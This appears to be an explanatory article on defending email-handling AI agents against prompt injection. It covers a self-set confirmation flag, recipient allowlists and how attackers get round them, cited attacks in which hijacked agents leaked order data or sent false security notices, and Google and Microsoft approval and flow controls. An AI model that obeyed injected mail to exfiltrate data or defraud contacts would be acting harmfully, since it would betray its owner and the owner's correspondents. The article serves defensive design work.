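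Some software checks for approval but lets the model supply it. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) is a developer's account of one such program, which connects AI assistants to Proton Mail. Its sending tools run only if the assistant passes a flag marked "confirmed", which it should do only after showing the user the recipient, subject and text. A hijacked assistant could set the flag without asking anyone. The developer acknowledges this, calling the check "a speed bump and not a wall". To prevent this, the user's click would have to go directly to the sending software through a channel the model can't write to.

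### Where the software first saw an address

A recipient allowlist is a firmer limit because it doesn't depend on the model or on anyone paying attention. The furniture firm's invoice rule needs only one address on the list, but an assistant that handles general correspondence needs many, and the owner can't name them all in advance.

Considus can build a list of allowed recipients automatically by recording where each address appeared. The assistant may write to an address from the From, To, Cc or Reply-To line of a message, but not to one that appeared only in the text or an attachment. The owner can add exceptions in a configuration file that the assistant can't access. A fake notice telling the assistant to send bills to a "backup address" would therefore fail if that address appeared only in the notice's text.

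An attacker can get around this rule because, as Considus states it, his own From address counts as a correspondent. He can ask for the data in a reply, as Zenity did in its attack on the replica of McKinsey's agent, or put another of his addresses in the Cc line, which the rule also permits. The rule would also prevent the agent from copying in a customer's husband when she asks for this and gives his address in the text of her email.

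A stricter list would include only people the owner has already written to. That would keep the attacker's address out until the owner or the agent had answered the attacker, but the agent couldn't reply to new customers. The firm can let the agent send ordinary correspondence to people on the strict list and send anyone else only a fixed sentence with the date of an order placed from their own address.

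An allowlist of recipients doesn't prevent fraud aimed at the people on it. Wu and colleagues' hijacked agents, for example, sent false security notices to contacts, who would be on almost any allowlist. To prevent such fraud, software would have to limit what the agent may write to these contacts, or a person would have to read the messages before they are sent.

Considus also restricts the From line of outgoing mail to the owner's addresses, so an injected instruction can't make the program send mail in the name of the owner's accountant.

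### Removing tools, slowing them down and repairing the damage

Considus offers three modes. In read-only mode, the assistant has no tool that can change mail or files. In "organise" mode, it can also file, label and draft, but the program withholds the five tools that send mail. Full mode includes every tool. Considus is designed to withhold a tool rather than refuse its use, because someone can argue with a refusal. But a refusal by software is as firm as withholding the tool if nothing the model writes can override it.

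| Control | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Sending, deleting, changing settings | False summaries, and leaks through images, links or web access |
| Drafts only | Mail leaving without a person | Someone sends a bad draft in a hurry |
| Filing but no deleting | Loss of messages | The agent moves a warning to a folder nobody opens |
| Recipient allowlist | Leaks to unlisted addresses | Fraud against people on the list |
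| Sending limit | Mass phishing, long reply loops | One email leaks the most valuable secret |
| Delay before sending | Harm that someone notices in time | Mail goes out at night, when nobody is looking |
| Trash folder instead of deletion | Permanent loss | The owner misses a message until she looks there |
| Log | Nothing directly | The same attack works again until someone reads the log |

An agent that can only write drafts can still be a nuisance. Wu and colleagues cluttered mailboxes with useless drafts, which they could have done even if the agents had no sending tool. The agent's drafts also go in the same folder as the owner's, so the software should mark which ones the agent wrote.

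A limit on how many emails an agent can send needs to be paired with a limit on the size of each email. If one email can carry a hundred rows of data, as Zenity estimated for its replica, an agent limited to 50 emails a day could leak 300 open orders in just three emails.

Undo works far better for deletion than for sending. The owner can retrieve a message from the trash days later, but she has no reliable way to recall an email once it reaches someone else's server. Delaying each email by ten minutes gives her a chance to stop a bad one during the day. For mail the agent writes overnight, the delay would have to last until morning, which would make the agent much like one that only writes drafts.

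She should also know in advance how to stop the agent. Users can pause Cowork in the middle of a step. If the agent runs on her own computer, she can find out where her mail account lists connected programs and how to use her phone to disconnect them.

### Google's controls on flows

*Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (Quinney, 2026) describes Google's controls for automated flows in Studio. Classifiers scan for prompt injections, and another check compares the prompt, context and output as the flow runs. If the text of an email appears to be steering the model away from its task, Studio stops the flow.

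Because these detectors can miss an attack, Google also gives each flow its own credentials, with only the permissions its steps need. A flow that sends mail through Gmail can't open Drive or Chat. Quinney acknowledges that a hijacked flow could still reach the user's Gmail data. At the furniture firm, these permissions might keep the delivery flow out of the payroll file, but it could still reach the owner's letters to her solicitor.

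An administrator can also require the flow's owner to approve any email to an outside recipient. The requests wait on a page Google calls the approvals hub. At 40 delivery answers a day, this would put the firm back in the third row of the invented table. Studio's data loss prevention (DLP) rules can be more selective. They allow an action, ask for confirmation or block it, depending on which data the flow has used and who would see the result. The firm could let routine answers through and ask for confirmation only when a flow has used more sensitive material.

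Another kind of rule blocks Gemini from accessing chosen Drive files, such as those with the label "Financial". This suits the payroll file, which isn't needed to answer any customer's question. The rule can't protect the order sheet from the delivery flow, because the flow has to read that sheet. It also doesn't cover messages in the mailbox.

Google's logs record each action with the flow's identifier and the user whose authority it ran under. From a log entry, an administrator can, for example, open a dashboard, pause all flows or withdraw one flow's access to Drive. Unlike Yue's messages to OpenClaw, these commands don't depend on the model following them. Quinney describes how the protections work but reports no tests of how often they stop an attack.

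### Microsoft's setting for external email

Microsoft announced a comparable control for Cowork on 7 December 2026. KBY Technologies' *MC1583195*, named after Microsoft's notice number, reports that early-access customers would start receiving it that month and others from mid-December. Administrators choose one of three options for mail sent outside the organisation.

| Option | A single email | A recurring task |
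|---|---|---|
| Allow (default) | The user confirms it | The user can approve the task once for all later runs |
| Require approval | The user confirms it | The user confirms every email, on every run |
| Restrict | Cowork saves a draft | Cowork saves a draft |

The setting applies to replies and forwards as well as new mail. Under "Restrict", the administrator can list outside domains that Cowork may still write to, with or without the option of one-time approval. If the rules block any recipient of a message, Cowork doesn't send it to anyone. If nobody answers an approval request in time, Cowork saves the email as a draft and marks the task as needing attention. The notice doesn't include the time limit.

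The approval default is weakest for recurring tasks, because a user who has approved such a task once no longer approves each action. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026) nonetheless tells users, "You approve each action before it happens". KBY Technologies worries that by the tenth run the user may have forgotten what the task can send and to whom.

The timing of approval is an even bigger problem for tasks that start when an email arrives, which Cowork also supports, because users can authorise such a task's actions when they create it. If the furniture firm's owner did this for delivery answers, she would be approving replies to messages that nobody had yet written, including an attacker's. With "Require approval", she would decide after the attacker's message arrived, when she had something to check.

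The setting doesn't restrict mail inside the organisation, so even "Restrict" wouldn't have blocked the internal forward the fraudsters wanted in Sublime's October example. Cowork normally prompts the user for approval before sending internal mail too, but the user can turn off the prompts for the rest of a conversation. A subsidiary on a separate domain counts as external unless the administrator has registered that domain as the organisation's own.

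Microsoft also has a rule that stops Copilot from processing external emails. This would address the problem earlier, at least until a colleague forwards the message. Topedia's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* describes the rule as a preview that is off by default, with general release planned for February 2027.

### How much waiting is worth it

KBY Technologies considers Microsoft's default reasonable for a trial but weak as a long-term policy. It expects most organisations that review the setting to choose "Require approval" for general staff, and those with regulated or client data to prefer "Restrict" with exceptions. It also repeats a warning from the site WindowsForum about approval fatigue, where people asked to approve every email stop reading before they click. WindowsForum's author would start with "Restrict" and a short list of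 exceptions.

For an agent that reads strangers' mail, saving drafts for the owner to send seems a better starting point than asking the owner to click "Approve". Opening a draft and sending it by hand takes longer, so the owner may read it more carefully. However, Wu and colleagues point out that mandatory approval disrupts automation, and a firm that has to send every routine answer by hand may reasonably question whether it needs an agent.

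In its guidance for personal accounts, Microsoft warns that Copilot may "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions" and makes the user responsible for what it does. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, used Yue's case in March 2026 to criticise companies that blame the algorithm when something goes wrong. Ahmed reports that she wants a full audit that shows what failed and who is responsible. A user's approval click is a poor substitute for such an audit if the approval screen didn't show the user what was wrong.

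The furniture firm can use different controls for different kinds of mail. The agent can forward invoices to accounts without approval, and it needs only read access to write the morning summary. If a customer writes at midnight to ask when her bench will arrive, the agent can send the date at once, in the fixed sentence. If she also asks for a discount that she says the owner promised, the agent can draft an answer, but she will have to wait until the owner has read it.
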